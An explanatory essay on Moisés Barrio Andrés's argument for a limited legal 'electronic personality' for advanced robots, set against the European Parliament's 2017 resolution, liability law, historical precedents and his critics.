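# Moisés Barrio Andrés on legal personhood for robots and "electronic personality"

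## Barrio Andrés and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal

Moisés Barrio Andrés is a Spanish jurist who argues that the law should create a limited legal status for the most advanced robots and artificial intelligence systems. He calls the holder of that status an "electronic person" or a "robotic person" (*persona robótica*), and he defends the status as a practical tool for problems of liability, commerce and taxation. In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (2024), he stresses that he does not want robots to have the same rights as human beings, and he counts himself among the few authors who support a legal status for robots. Most lawyers, in Spain and elsewhere, regard robots only as objects.

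The idea of an electronic person was already being discussed in European politics when Barrio Andrés first wrote about it. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that mentioned "electronic persons" as one possible way to settle who should pay for the harm that robots do. Barrio Andrés relies on this resolution, but he describes it as going further than its text does.

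### The author and his texts

Barrio Andrés is a *letrado* (legal counsel) of the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government on legal matters. He also directs a postgraduate programme in legal technology at the Complutense University's School of Legal Practice in Madrid. He worked on internet law before turning to robots, and he wants lawyers to treat robot law (*Derecho de los Robots*) as a separate branch of law that would adapt existing rules where they suffice and otherwise create new ones.

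Barrio Andrés defines robots broadly. In the strict sense, a robot gathers data through sensors, processes it and acts on the world without a human operator. This excludes a remote-controlled car, which needs a driver, and a laptop with a camera, which does not act physically. But he also includes AI software without a body, because he expects robotics and AI to merge, much as telephone service became another internet service. Only the most advanced of these systems are candidates for electronic personality.

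Barrio Andrés sets out his view in five texts, some more fully than others. The first full statement is a 2018 article in the *Revista de Derecho Privado*, "Hacia una personalidad electrónica para los robots" ("Towards an electronic personality for robots"), which he cites again in 2024 for the rights and duties that the status could include. The collective volume he edited, Barrio Andrés (2018), *Derecho de los Robots*, appeared in March 2018, and a second edition, Barrio Andrés and Aransay Alejandre (2019), *Derecho de los robots*, followed in November 2019.

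The book is an imperfect guide to Barrio Andrés's own views. He wrote one of its ten chapters, on the move from internet law to robot law, while Ana María Aransay Alejandre wrote the section on recognising electronic personality. Other contributors hold views that are hard to reconcile with his. According to Caballero Trenado's (2019) review in *Reseña*, Juan Gómez-Riesco thinks it difficult to recognise a personality for robots at present and wants existing liability law to cover the damage they cause. Mario Segura Alastrué objects to a levy on robots as a double tax on capital, whereas Barrio Andrés lists taxation among the uses of electronic personality.

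In September 2018, Barrio Andrés followed with a short policy paper for the Elcano Institute, a Madrid think tank. In *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho*, Barrio Andrés (2018) argues for robot law as a discipline and lists the electronic person among the Parliament's ideas, but does not argue for it himself. He does so in his two 2024 articles. *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* ("Once more on the robotic person"), from early that year, is the fuller defence. The later article, *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots* ("Current issues in robot law") (Barrio Andrés, 2024), is a survey with a more cautious passage on the same subject.

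### What it means to be a person in law

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties. A person can own a house, sign a contract, owe a debt, sue and be sued. Modern legal systems recognise human beings as natural persons simply because they are human. Companies, associations and foundations are juridical persons, which act through human representatives such as directors. Legislators gave them this status because they considered it useful.

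A company's legal personality gives victims somebody to sue and separates the company's assets from those of its shareholders. If a limited company's delivery van injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the company, which pays out of its own assets. The shareholders can lose what they invested, but the pedestrian cannot normally claim their homes.

Legal personhood can also include more or fewer rights. A company has patrimonial rights, or rights with economic value, such as owning land and being owed money, but it cannot marry or vote. Calling something a person in this technical sense therefore doesn't specify how many rights it has, or imply that it has consciousness or moral worth.

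In *De Nuevo*, Barrio Andrés recalls a dispute between two nineteenth-century German jurists over what a juridical person really is. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only humans were really persons and that a company was a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because doing so is useful. The legislator who created the fiction could set its terms and end it. Otto von Gierke held that a corporate body was real, because people who organise themselves for a common purpose form a new will, distinct from the sum of their individual wills. Savigny's theory could accommodate robots, since a legislator who can create one kind of person can presumably create another. Gierke's theory fits robots much less well, because a robot is not a group of people with a shared purpose.

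Barrio Andrés writes in *Cuestiones actuales* that existing law generally treats robots of every type as movable goods. The only significant exception he names is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Because a robot is legally a thing that others can own, it cannot own anything itself. It therefore cannot owe compensation, and a victim has to find a human or a company that does.

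### Three ways of making someone pay

How hard that search is depends on the kind of liability. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a cyclist and breaks her arm.

Under fault liability, the cyclist has to show that somebody was careless, for example that the operator failed to supervise the robot or the owner ignored a warning about its brakes. If everybody took reasonable care, she gets no compensation.

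Under strict liability, she needs to prove only that she suffered damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The owner must pay even if he was not at fault, just as the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for its bite in some legal systems.

Product liability falls on the producer. Under the European directive that applied in 2017 (Directive 85/374/EEC), the cyclist had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the damage. This resembles strict liability because she did not have to prove carelessness, but it adds the requirement to prove a defect. In the United States, Barrio Andrés explains, state courts apply strict liability to units that depart from their intended design but disagree on whether to apply a fault standard or a strict one when the design itself is flawed.

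The European Parliament started from the problem that robots that learn pose for these rules. In the preamble to its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be regarded as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. Existing rules work when the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways nobody foresaw, and it may have left the factory with no identifiable defect. Members concluded that in such cases the traditional rules would not be enough to identify who should pay.

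This reasoning is strong for fault liability and fairly strong for product liability. It is weaker for strict liability, which does not depend on foresight. The European Parliament conceded in the same preamble that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does. *Civil law rules on robotics*, The Parliament Magazine's report on the debate in the chamber, also mentions the EU's machinery and general product safety directives among the laws that already covered robots. So a legislator who accepts the Parliament's diagnosis can still choose from several remedies, most of which do not make the robot a legal person.

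### Paragraph 59

The remedies are in paragraph 59, at the end of the resolution's chapter on liability. Earlier in the chapter, members asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation on the legal questions that robotics and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years. They left it to the Commission to evaluate whether the legislation should be based on strict liability or on a "risk management" approach, which makes the person best able to reduce a risk liable for it. In paragraph 56 they added that, at least at the present stage, responsibility had to lie with a human and not with a robot. They also said that a trainer's share of the responsibility should be greater the more the robot could learn and the longer its training had lasted.

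Paragraph 59 then asks the Commission, when it assesses the impact of its future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Six follow as examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, which producers or owners would take out, as they do for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund, with a purpose wider than paying for damage that no insurance covers;
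- (c) limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to such a fund, or who joins with the others to insure the robot;
- (d) a decision between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot enters the market and regular payments during its lifetime;
- (e) an individual registration number in an EU register, through which anyone dealing with a robot could find out about its fund, the contributors and the limits of liability for damage to property;
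- (f) a specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause, and possibly the use of that status wherever robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

The first five options need no new kind of legal person. Humans and companies put up the money, and a victim can use the registration number to find it. Together, these options would reproduce much of what makes a company useful, namely a known pool of assets and a cap on contributors' losses. The cap would be limited, however, because members said in paragraph 52 that, outside cases of property damage, the law should not restrict what a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

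Only option (f) would change who counts as a person, and it is the least developed of the six. Members did not specify which rights would accompany an electronic person's duty to pay for damage, or where it would get the money, although the funds in the earlier options are an obvious candidate.

The Parliament's resolution was not binding. Under the EU treaties, the Commission proposes legislation, and the Parliament can only request a proposal. EU Reporter's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted after the vote that the Commission could refuse as long as it gave reasons.

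Reports differ on the size of the majority that passed the resolution. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's official online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Amendments had changed the text drafted by the rapporteur, the Luxembourg Social Democrat Mady Delvaux. Agence Europe reported her complaint that a coalition of the right had refused an open debate.

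### The resolution in Barrio Andrés's summary

In *De Nuevo*, Barrio Andrés condenses the resolution into seven main lines of work for the legislator: a European agency for robotics and AI, a voluntary code of ethics, a set of liability rules, the creation of an "estatuto de persona electrónica" (statute of electronic person), a study of employment and tax models, security and privacy by design, and a European register of intelligent robots. He had published the same list almost word for word in the Elcano paper six years earlier.

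This list gives a misleading impression of the electronic person's place in the resolution. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider such a status in the long run, as the last of six options for handling liability. Barrio Andrés's summary presents it as something to create, gives no time frame, and lists it as a separate project alongside the liability rules. It also omits the statement that responsibility must for the present lie with a human. Later in the same article, he goes a little further and writes that the Parliament proposed to admit the electronic person for cases in which robots make intelligent autonomous decisions.

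The Spanish version of paragraph 59(f) includes the words "a largo plazo", as the quotation in Valente (2019), *La persona electrónica*, confirms, so translation does not explain the difference. Brevity explains some of it, since there is no room for every qualification in seven lines. Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera (2024), like Barrio Andrés, single out the creation and granting of an electronic personality as a notable recommendation of the resolution. But a brief summary can keep the qualifications. In one sentence of a news report, the German broadcaster DW said that the Parliament urged the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run.

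The shortened version makes the idea look closer to official policy than it was. The resolution shows only that in 2017 a large majority in the Parliament was willing to have the Commission examine the idea of an electronic person. The case for the status has to rest on Barrio Andrés's own reasons.

His proposal is also broader than the Parliament's in one respect. The Parliament asked for a definition of the smart robot that would take into account "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. Barrio Andrés would extend the robotic person to software robots without a body, provided they show a degree of autonomy and interact with people.

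## Why he thinks advanced robots need a legal status

In *De Nuevo*, Barrio Andrés moves between robotics, Roman law and recent Spanish statutes, and he does not number his steps. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. A robot is a system that senses, thinks and acts, and AI software will end up in the same legal category.
2. Robots combine three properties that set them apart from earlier technologies: they have bodies, they are unpredictable, and people respond to them socially.
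3. These properties defeat liability rules that rest on fault and causation.
4. A robot has to be a person before it can be liable, and legal personality is a technique that legislators may use where they find it useful.
5. Legislators have already used it for companies, and more recently for a lagoon and a river.
6. The law has also changed its mind about the status of human beings, so the present line between persons and things need not be permanent.

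He concludes that nothing prevents the law from recognising an electronic person. Steps 4 to 6 can show only that a legislator could do this, so the reason for doing it has to come mainly from the liability problem in step 3.

### 1. Robots and software in one category

The formula "sense, think, act" comes from the researchers Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, and Barrio Andrés uses it much as the American legal scholar Ryan Calo does. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo treats all three abilities as matters of degree. Humans largely steer NASA's Mars rover from Earth, for example, but it still "thinks" a little because it can reject a command that would send it over a cliff. Acting is harder to define. Calo holds that a machine does not act if it merely provides information, but he allows for odd cases, such as a room in which a projected figure walks about, talks to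 visitors and orders takeaway food on credit. He thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that this system acts on the world.

Barrio Andrés starts from the same definition but largely abandons its distinction between robots and software, because he expects the two to merge, as telephony and the internet did, until separating them is no longer useful. The American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin was more careful. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he also expected the boundary to blur, but he wrote that nobody yet knew whether it would.

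The prediction is reasonable, but merging robots and software creates a difficulty that telephony never had. The two people on a call stay the same whichever wire carries it, but this merger affects the thing that is supposed to become a legal person, and a creditor has to know who owes him money. A delivery robot has one body that can be stamped with a number, while a program can run as a thousand copies at once, and its owner can delete it when a claim arrives. Calo raises a related puzzle about a self-aware program that demands both the right to copy itself and the right to vote, which together would overwhelm any system of government. Barrio Andrés asks for neither right, but a debtor that its owner can duplicate or erase is still a problem for creditors. He would give every robot a unique identifier when it goes on the market, but he does not explain what counts as one robot when the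 robot is a program.

### 2. Embodiment, unpredictability and social impact

Calo calls the three properties embodiment, emergence and social valence. Embodiment matters to lawyers because a machine with a body can hurt people. Internet companies developed under generous legal protection. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and courts have limited compensation for lost data. EU and Spanish law also exempt online intermediaries from some liability. Calo thinks Congress would struggle to extend such immunity to machines that cause physical injuries, and Barrio Andrés writes that these exemptions would not protect the makers of robots.

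Balkin objects that physical harm is not an essential feature of the technology, and that lawyers notice it because judges and legislators had already limited liability for other kinds of harm online. An algorithm without a robot's body can lock a gate, trade securities, or defame or defraud somebody. All these cases involve a programmable system that interacts with its surroundings. Barrio Andrés accepts the objection and adds the case of avatars in virtual worlds. He can easily do so because he already wants to include software in the category. But having a body was the clearest difference between robots and the internet, so his argument now depends more on the other two properties.

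Unpredictability means that a system adapts to circumstances instead of repeating instructions. In his Elcano paper, Barrio Andrés gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat champions with moves that no human had thought of. Calo called this property "emergence" to avoid "autonomy", which suggests that a robot decides what to do. Calo warned that lawyers gain little, and may lose much, by pretending that contemporary robots have anything like intent. But when Barrio Andrés lists Calo's properties, he describes a robot that thinks and decides with some autonomy. The difference matters for liability, because unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to say which human should pay, while calling that behaviour a decision suggests that the robot itself might pay.

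The evidence for social impact comes from the psychologist Peter Kahn's experiments. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 met a humanoid robot that an operator controlled remotely. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, looking at an aquarium and playing a guessing game. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and intelligence, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. They also thought that people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or to be paid. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see it as a social and moral being.

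These answers fit poorly with Barrio Andrés's idea of an electronic person. The children would protect the robot's feelings but not pay it wages. He proposes roughly the opposite, mainly patrimonial rights, and denies that robots should have the same rights as humans. He also overstates the research when he calls it a surprising conclusion that robots might belong to a new basic category of being. Kahn's group presented this as a hypothesis in a 2011 conference paper, *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction*.

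Balkin doubts that people usually confuse robots with living things. He thinks they let a robot stand in for a human or an animal for certain purposes, and go back to treating it as an object when that suits them. For example, a soldier may mourn a bomb-disposal robot even though his government bought it because nobody would have to mourn its loss. Balkin calls this the "substitution effect", and it suggests that the law may have to treat robots differently for different purposes. Cofone (2018) likewise works field by field, using the same three properties to choose analogies for AI agents in areas such as copyright and the law of civil wrongs. Barrio Andrés goes directly from these properties to the claim that an independent electronic person is viable.

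### 3. Many contributors and changing code

Suppose a delivery robot breaks a cyclist's arm the day after downloading an update without its owner's knowledge. Several firms wrote parts of its software, the robot has since modified its own code, and it was receiving traffic data from other machines when the accident happened. Barrio Andrés lists the people who might be responsible in such a case: the owner, a user who gave a bad instruction, the distributor, the hardware manufacturer, the designer of the operating system and the programmer. Each may have contributed something, and possibly none of them controlled or even understood the whole system.

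Causation is also hard to prove, because a bug can arise from the combination of several people's work. Calo shows that a victim may also be unable to rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, she does not need to prove that the warehouse owner was careless, since such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness. But she must show that he had exclusive control of the barrel. If several robotic systems helped to diagnose and treat a hospital patient, perhaps nobody had exclusive control of what went wrong.

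In the Elcano paper, Barrio Andrés sorts these dangers into three risks. The "autonomy risk" comes from a system's own decisions, the "association risk" from close cooperation between people and machines, and the "network risk" from systems that work together through the cloud.

The problem is real, but it does not directly justify creating an electronic person. Balkin, whose account of the problem Barrio Andrés follows closely, thinks the key question, at least at this early stage, is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Barrio Andrés himself asks, as a minimum, for a wider system of product liability. He also wants robots and AI systems to carry black boxes, like those in aircraft, that record what the system did and the orders it received. These records would help investigators find the user who gave the bad instruction or the firm that wrote the faulty code, and so would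 make an electronic person less necessary.

Strict liability would also spare the cyclist much of the search if the law required one party, named in advance, such as the operator, to pay whatever the cause. Barrio Andrés grants that it may be a solution, but thinks it probably needs adjusting to new situations and may be inappropriate in criminal law. Balkin adds that it could stifle innovation. These are reasons to design strict liability carefully, and perhaps to cap it, but they don't yet justify making the robot itself owe the compensation.

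It would also be strange to make a cloud-connected robot owe compensation. Barrio Andrés writes that such systems are not autonomous entities, because other machines and central servers constantly update them. He says this to show why it is hard to decide which humans are responsible, but the same fact makes it just as hard to hold the robot responsible. If another firm's update caused the accident, the robot that hit the cyclist was only the last in a series of causes.

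### 4. Personality as a legal technique

Barrio Andrés argues that a robot must have legal personality to be responsible. This is true almost by definition, but it helps a legislator only if she has already decided that the robot should be liable. It is not a reason to choose the robot over its owner, operator or maker. A dog cannot owe compensation for a bite either, so legislators have made its keeper pay.

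To fill the gap, Barrio Andrés would have to show that a robot can do something as a debtor that a human or a company cannot. One possibility is that the robot would be insured, so the victim could claim without finding out who had made the mistake. But somebody has to pay for the insurance, and Barrio Andrés acknowledges that choosing how to finance it means identifying who should bear the cost of the damage. The legislator therefore has to answer the question that the robot's liability was supposed to settle, and can then make whoever should bear the cost insure the robot directly.

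The law could make a robot a person, at least on Savigny's fiction theory. Barrio Andrés also draws on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who went further than Savigny. Kelsen argued that even a natural person, in the legal sense, is the set of rules that give a human being rights and duties, treated as a unit, and not the human being themselves. A person is then a point of imputation, to which the law attaches rights, duties and the consequences of acts. On this view, humans and companies are persons in the same technical sense, and a legislator can create another such point for a robot.

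Barrio Andrés departs from Kelsen's view a few lines later, when he writes that human beings have personality simply because they are human, before any law grants it, while juridical persons owe theirs to a technical legal device. This position is closer to Savigny's, and it lets Barrio Andrés propose a useful fiction for robots without suggesting that human personality is equally artificial.

Barrio Andrés uses the criminal liability of companies to show how far the technique can stretch. Lawyers used to hold that a company could not commit a crime, because punishment presupposed personal blame. He says this began to change at the end of the twentieth century, partly because of international agreements against organised crime, and a growing number of countries now allow prosecutors to charge the company itself. If the law can attribute guilt to a company, it can surely give a robot a duty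 to pay damages.

A fine on a company works because shareholders and directors want to avoid another one. Losing its assets would not deter a robot that has no interest in keeping them. Barrio Andrés also observes that intent and due care are deeply human concepts, and that they are absent from a system whose designers made it unpredictable. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that robots will one day commit crimes. Balkin suggests a more limited legal fiction. The law could treat a robot as an agent for the single purpose of attributing intent to it, so that its owner is liable for its actions much as an employer is liable for an employee's.

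### 5. Companies, a lagoon and a river

Barrio Andrés also supports his argument by pointing to non-humans that already have a legal status, including familiar examples such as companies, associations and foundations. Spain's Law 19/2022 recognises the Mar Menor, a lagoon on the country's south-east coast, and its basin as a subject of rights. New Zealand has given legal personality to a river and appointed representatives to look after it. He also mentions a Hindu idol that counts as a person, and article 333 bis of the Spanish Civil Code, which has described animals as living beings endowed with sensitivity since a 2021 reform.

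The Mar Menor lagoon is a good counterexample to Gierke's view that a juridical person must be a group of humans with a common will, because Spanish law recognises it as a person even though it has no will. But its personality lets humans defend it against damage, and nobody expects it to pay for damage. Neither the lagoon nor the river is therefore much of a model for electronic personality, whose main purpose would be to let robots owe money.

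Article 333 bis leaves animals under the law of property as far as that is compatible with their nature and with the rules that protect them, and it does not make them persons. If anything, it shows that a legislator can stop treating something as an ordinary thing without making it a person.

Companies are a better precedent, because they can owe money. A foundation is perhaps the closest, since it has assets and a purpose but no shareholders. But humans provide and manage the assets of both. Barrio Andrés points out that the idea of a juridical person was also controversial and rejected at first, and that every legal system later adopted it. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the electronic person just because it sounds odd, but it is not evidence that the idea will succeed, since lawyers have also been right to reject many ideas.

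### 6. Slaves, married women and robots

Finally, Barrio Andrés infers from history that the content of legal status depends on time and culture, for robots as well as for humans. He recalls that Roman law treated slaves as things and only some free citizens as persons in the full sense. The Prussian code of 1794 still authorised the slave trade, and the United States abolished slavery only in 1865. Until a law of 2 May 1975, married women in Spain needed their husbands' consent to perform legal acts. He writes that recognising an electronic person seems no more anomalous than treating a human being as a thing.

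This history shows that legal status can change, but not that robots should benefit from the next change. Slaves and married women were human beings to whom the law wrongly denied rights, and the reforms recognised something that had always been true of them. Barrio Andrés can hardly disagree, since he holds that human personality comes before the law, and he does not claim that robots have a similar entitlement. Slavery is also an odd standard of comparison, because it was a terrible misuse of the law's categories, and a proposal can be less anomalous than slavery and still be a bad idea.

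Rojo Gallego-Burín (2020), in *Los fundamentos históricos del sistema jurídico versus la personalidad electrónica*, draws the opposite lesson from the history of slavery. She quotes an early version of the comparison, from a 2018 book chapter by Barrio Andrés, and responds with the details of Roman law. A Roman slave could reason and act, but he could not own property, be a creditor or debtor, or make a will. He could do business only as his owner's instrument. If he injured somebody, his owner was responsible and could either pay compensation or hand over the slave, an arrangement called noxal liability. She argues that robots are also things with a certain intelligence that belong to somebody, and suggests continuing the tradition by making their owners liable.

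This is a strong reply to the idea that a robot needs personality before the law can deal with the harm it does, because Roman lawyers dealt with harm by intelligent agents whom they did not regard as persons. Their rules would need some amendment for robots, though. In a passage from the jurist Ulpian that Rojo Gallego-Burín quotes, an owner who knew about a killing by his slave was liable in full, while one who did not know could limit his loss by surrendering the slave. If robot owners could limit their loss in the same way, a cyclist whose arm was broken by a delivery robot might receive only the damaged robot, which would be little compensation.

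Rojo Gallego-Burín then argues that robots cannot be persons. She traces the concept from the philosopher Boethius, who defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, to Kant, who tied personality to the capacity to give oneself laws. In her view, machines lack this capacity, and calling them persons would endanger human dignity. She rejects companies as a precedent because a company always has humans behind it who have joined together for a common end.

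Her Roman evidence does not support this part of the argument, because legal personality in Rome did not depend on rationality alone. Roman law denied legal capacity to slaves, who had reason and will, and granted rights and duties to some entities that were not human. She also says that robots obviously have no rights to life, honour, property or a wage. But whether a robot could own property is the question in dispute, and Barrio Andrés does not ask for a robot's right to life. The Mar Menor law, which came two years after her article, is another counterexample to her claim about the humans behind every juridical person.

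Rojo Gallego-Burín raises a simpler objection, which does not depend on Boethius or Kant, when she asks what electronic personality would be for if there is a human behind the robot. A Roman owner could pay for his slave's wrongs without the slave becoming a person. An owner, operator or manufacturer can likewise pay for the harm a robot causes, so Barrio Andrés needs to show what giving the robot its own legal status would add.

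## What the electronic person could do, and how he has qualified the idea

In *De Nuevo*, Barrio Andrés briefly describes the electronic person as a new kind of legal subject halfway between a person and a thing, but he has never drafted a statute for it. He writes that, at the very least, the most advanced robots could have obligations and some form of legal personality. A robot with only this minimum could owe compensation but would have no assets to pay it with.

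He also lists possible additions, which he had developed in his 2018 article. The robot could enter legal relationships in its own name and have standing in court, so a victim could sue it and it could sue a customer who had not paid. The law would also recognise it to some extent as a subject, mainly by giving it patrimonial rights.

### Rights, duties and limits

One of Barrio Andrés's examples is a self-driving car that works through a ride-hailing app such as Uber or Cabify. He does not develop it, but such a car could presumably charge passengers, keep the fares, pay for its own repairs and owe compensation to anybody it ran over. At present a company does all this. He expects robots to negotiate and to appear before public authorities and courts one day, but he does not explain who would speak for them there, as directors do for a company. If a robot's operator instructed its lawyer,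 the operator might be willing to let the robot lose, as long as the judgment against it protected the operator.

He denies that robots would have the same rights as humans. Lambea Rueda (2019), in *Robótica, cine y Derecho*, describes the 2018 proposal similarly, writing that defenders of the idea would give robots economic rights and duties but no personality rights, which protect things like a human being's honour, privacy and image. She finds this split inadmissible because it avoids the question of whether a robot is a subject or an object. But anything that can own property and owe money is already a subject in law, so the proposal does answer her question. Her better objection is that its defenders argue backwards, from the difficulty of dividing liability among humans to a claim about what robots are.

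Barrio Andrés would also apply the status to acts that a human and a machine perform together, and he mentions a special personality for humans whose bodies incorporate robotic parts. This special personality seems unnecessary, because someone with a robotic arm is already a person and can owe damages.

The status might also have a role in taxation, through what Barrio Andrés calls an automation tax. In *Cuestiones actuales*, he explains that people want such a tax because employers pay social contributions for human workers but not for robots, which encourages them to automate. He says the idea has failed so far because legislators fear discouraging innovation, and because nobody knows how to measure the jobs a given machine has displaced or which robots to tax. Making the robot a person solves neither problem. Once legislators have decided which robots to tax, they can tax the owners, as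 they do with cars.

Authorship is the other possible use. Current law requires a human author, and in *De Nuevo* he writes that some proposals to change this rest on solid arguments. By the end of 2024, he reports, Spanish and EU courts had refused in their first rulings to let a robot or an AI system hold a copyright or a patent. He contrasts these with a Chinese ruling that protected a text written by AI, and concludes that the answer depends largely on legal culture. He reads too much into the Chinese case, because a court can protect a text and still give the rights in it to the company that ran the software. Spanish authors also have moral rights, such as the right to be named, so authorship would not fit easily within a status he describes as mainly patrimonial, or concerned with property.

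### Register, identifier, insurance and black boxes

Barrio Andrés attaches three practical measures to the status. A public register would list the robots, each robot would receive a unique identifier when it went on the market, and each would have insurance against damage to third parties. These measures would complement the black-box recorders he proposes.

After an accident, the victim would use the identifier to find the robot's entry in the register, and from there the insurer. This sensible system closely resembles the one for cars, which have number plates and compulsory insurance but are not legal persons. Lambea Rueda accepts the recorders, the insurance and the register but rejects electronic personality.

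The register would also need a rule for which robots to include. In *Cuestiones actuales* he defines a robot so broadly that a programmable thermostat counts as one, although he sets such simple devices aside because they raise no unusual legal problems. Neither of his 2024 articles offers a test for the "most advanced" robots. Manufacturers would need a clearer boundary than an academic definition might, because they have to know before a sale whether a robot is legally a thing or a person.

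### Who pays after a €500,000 accident

Take a registered delivery robot that knocks down a cyclist and causes €500,000 of harm. Its insurance covers €300,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Under ordinary liability, the operator owes the whole €500,000 if it is strictly liable. The insurer pays €300,000 and the operator pays the other €200,000, as long as it has the money. If the cyclist can prove that the robot was defective, she can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. But if the law requires fault, nobody was careless and she cannot prove a defect, nobody owes her anything. The insurance may not help her either, because a liability insurer normally pays only when the policyholder is liable.

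Under Barrio Andrés's scheme, the robot itself owes €500,000. The insurer pays €300,000 on its behalf, leaving €200,000. Whether the rest is paid depends on choices he leaves open. The robot may own nothing, it may have saved some of its earnings (say €40,000), or the law may keep the operator liable for whatever the robot cannot pay.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Others pay | Cyclist's uncompensated loss |
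|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability; no carelessness and no provable defect | €0 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Strict liability of a solvent operator | €300,000 | €200,000 (operator) | €0 |
| Only the robot is liable; it owns nothing | €300,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Only the robot is liable; it has saved €40,000 | €300,000 | €40,000 (robot) | €160,000 |
| The robot is liable; a solvent operator owes the rest | €300,000 | €200,000 (operator) | €0 |
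| No electronic person; insurance pays regardless of fault | €300,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

The cyclist is clearly better off with an electronic person than in the first row, where she gets nothing. But if the electronic person has no money, she gets the same amount as in the last row, where the legislator has only required the insurer to pay regardless of fault. If the operator has to cover the rest, she gets €500,000, the same as under strict liability.

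His 2024 articles do not settle who should fund the insurance. *Cuestiones actuales* refers to other authors' work on registration and an insurance fund. In discussing self-driving cars, it also quotes the American law professor Michael Froomkin, who suggested a general fund that manufacturers, users or even the whole public could pay for through taxes or premiums. The choice matters because if manufacturers pay, the price of a robot will reflect the harm it does, whereas if the public pays, the maker of a dangerous robot contributes no more than anybody else.

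He also doesn't say whether humans would remain liable for the missing €200,000. There is a hint in *Cuestiones actuales*, where he says that treating companies as persons is useful partly because it limits their shareholders' liability, and that a robotic person could bring similar social benefits. If he means that an owner's liability should stop at the robot's own assets and insurance, this benefit would come at the cyclist's expense. One reason to limit shareholders' losses is that most people who buy shares in a delivery company have no control over its vans. That reason doesn't apply to a robot's operator, who chose to send it out on the road.

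Personality could still add something to insurance and registration. If the operator went bankrupt, the operator's bank could not take money that belonged to the robot, so that money would be available to the cyclist. The advantage is small, because the operator could keep emptying the robot's account unless the law required it to leave money there. A legislator willing to impose that requirement could simply require more insurance instead.

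Personality would matter more if the robot had no owner to sue. Barrio Andrés mentions authors who have studied whether a robot or an AI system could own itself, but he says they take the question to an extreme and does not adopt the idea.

### His texts from 2018 to 2024

In his 2018 Elcano paper, Barrio Andrés wrote that human rights should both guide and restrict robot law.

In the second edition of *Derecho de los Robots*, published in November 2019, Barrio Andrés turned this concern into the first of his general principles of robot law. The *principio de indemnidad* requires the law to protect humans from any harm that a robot causes, and it would bind everyone from the designer to the user. He notes that a version of it appears in the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids robots to harm humans. But he wants a rule that courts can enforce, because breaking a merely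 ethical one has no legal consequences.

Barrio Andrés finds the legal basis in human dignity, which is inviolable under Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He would also extend to robotics a rule from the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, under which the interests and welfare of the human being prevail over the sole interest of society or science. He fears the robotics industry will be tempted to put the market before the individual.

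This principle is compatible with giving robots duties. But it puts the cyclist's interests before those of the market, so it would be hard to reconcile with leaving her to bear the missing €200,000 in order to protect the operator. He therefore has good reason, on his own principles, to keep humans liable for whatever the robot cannot pay. The cyclist would then be fully compensated, but the electronic person would add little to strict liability and compulsory insurance.

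In early 2024, *De Nuevo* defended the electronic person at length, though as a medium-term solution. *Cuestiones actuales*, from the end of that year, is much less enthusiastic. It starts from the view that robots are tools, and quotes the American scholars Neil Richards and William Smart, who compare them to hammers, power drills and web browsers. Barrio Andrés infers from this that legal personality for robots or AI is a remote possibility for now. Barring a revolutionary advance, he thinks machines are unlikely to become self-aware or sentient within the next decade in the way people usually associate with a legitimate claim to personhood.

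He does not find this reassuring. Without personality, he writes, it may be difficult to compensate victims and impossible to ban certain uses of robots, such as paedophile practices. The first worry repeats the liability problem. The second seems mistaken, since legislators regularly ban uses of objects, and a law against selling or owning robots for such practices would not require the robots to be legal persons.

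He then describes two situations in which society might still give robots some rights or protections. One is the legal fiction, modelled on the company, that he had defended in *De Nuevo*. The other, which he calls more plausible, depends on how people feel about robots.

### Protection based on empathy

The second route comes from Kate Darling, an American researcher who studies how people relate to robots. As Barrio Andrés presents her argument, people treat robots much as they treat animals, attributing feelings and intentions to them, and manufacturers design some social robots to provoke this reaction. Studies suggest that many people disapprove of harming a humanoid robot, even when they know it is a machine. If enough people feel this way, legislators may make it illegal to beat, torture or rape such robots.

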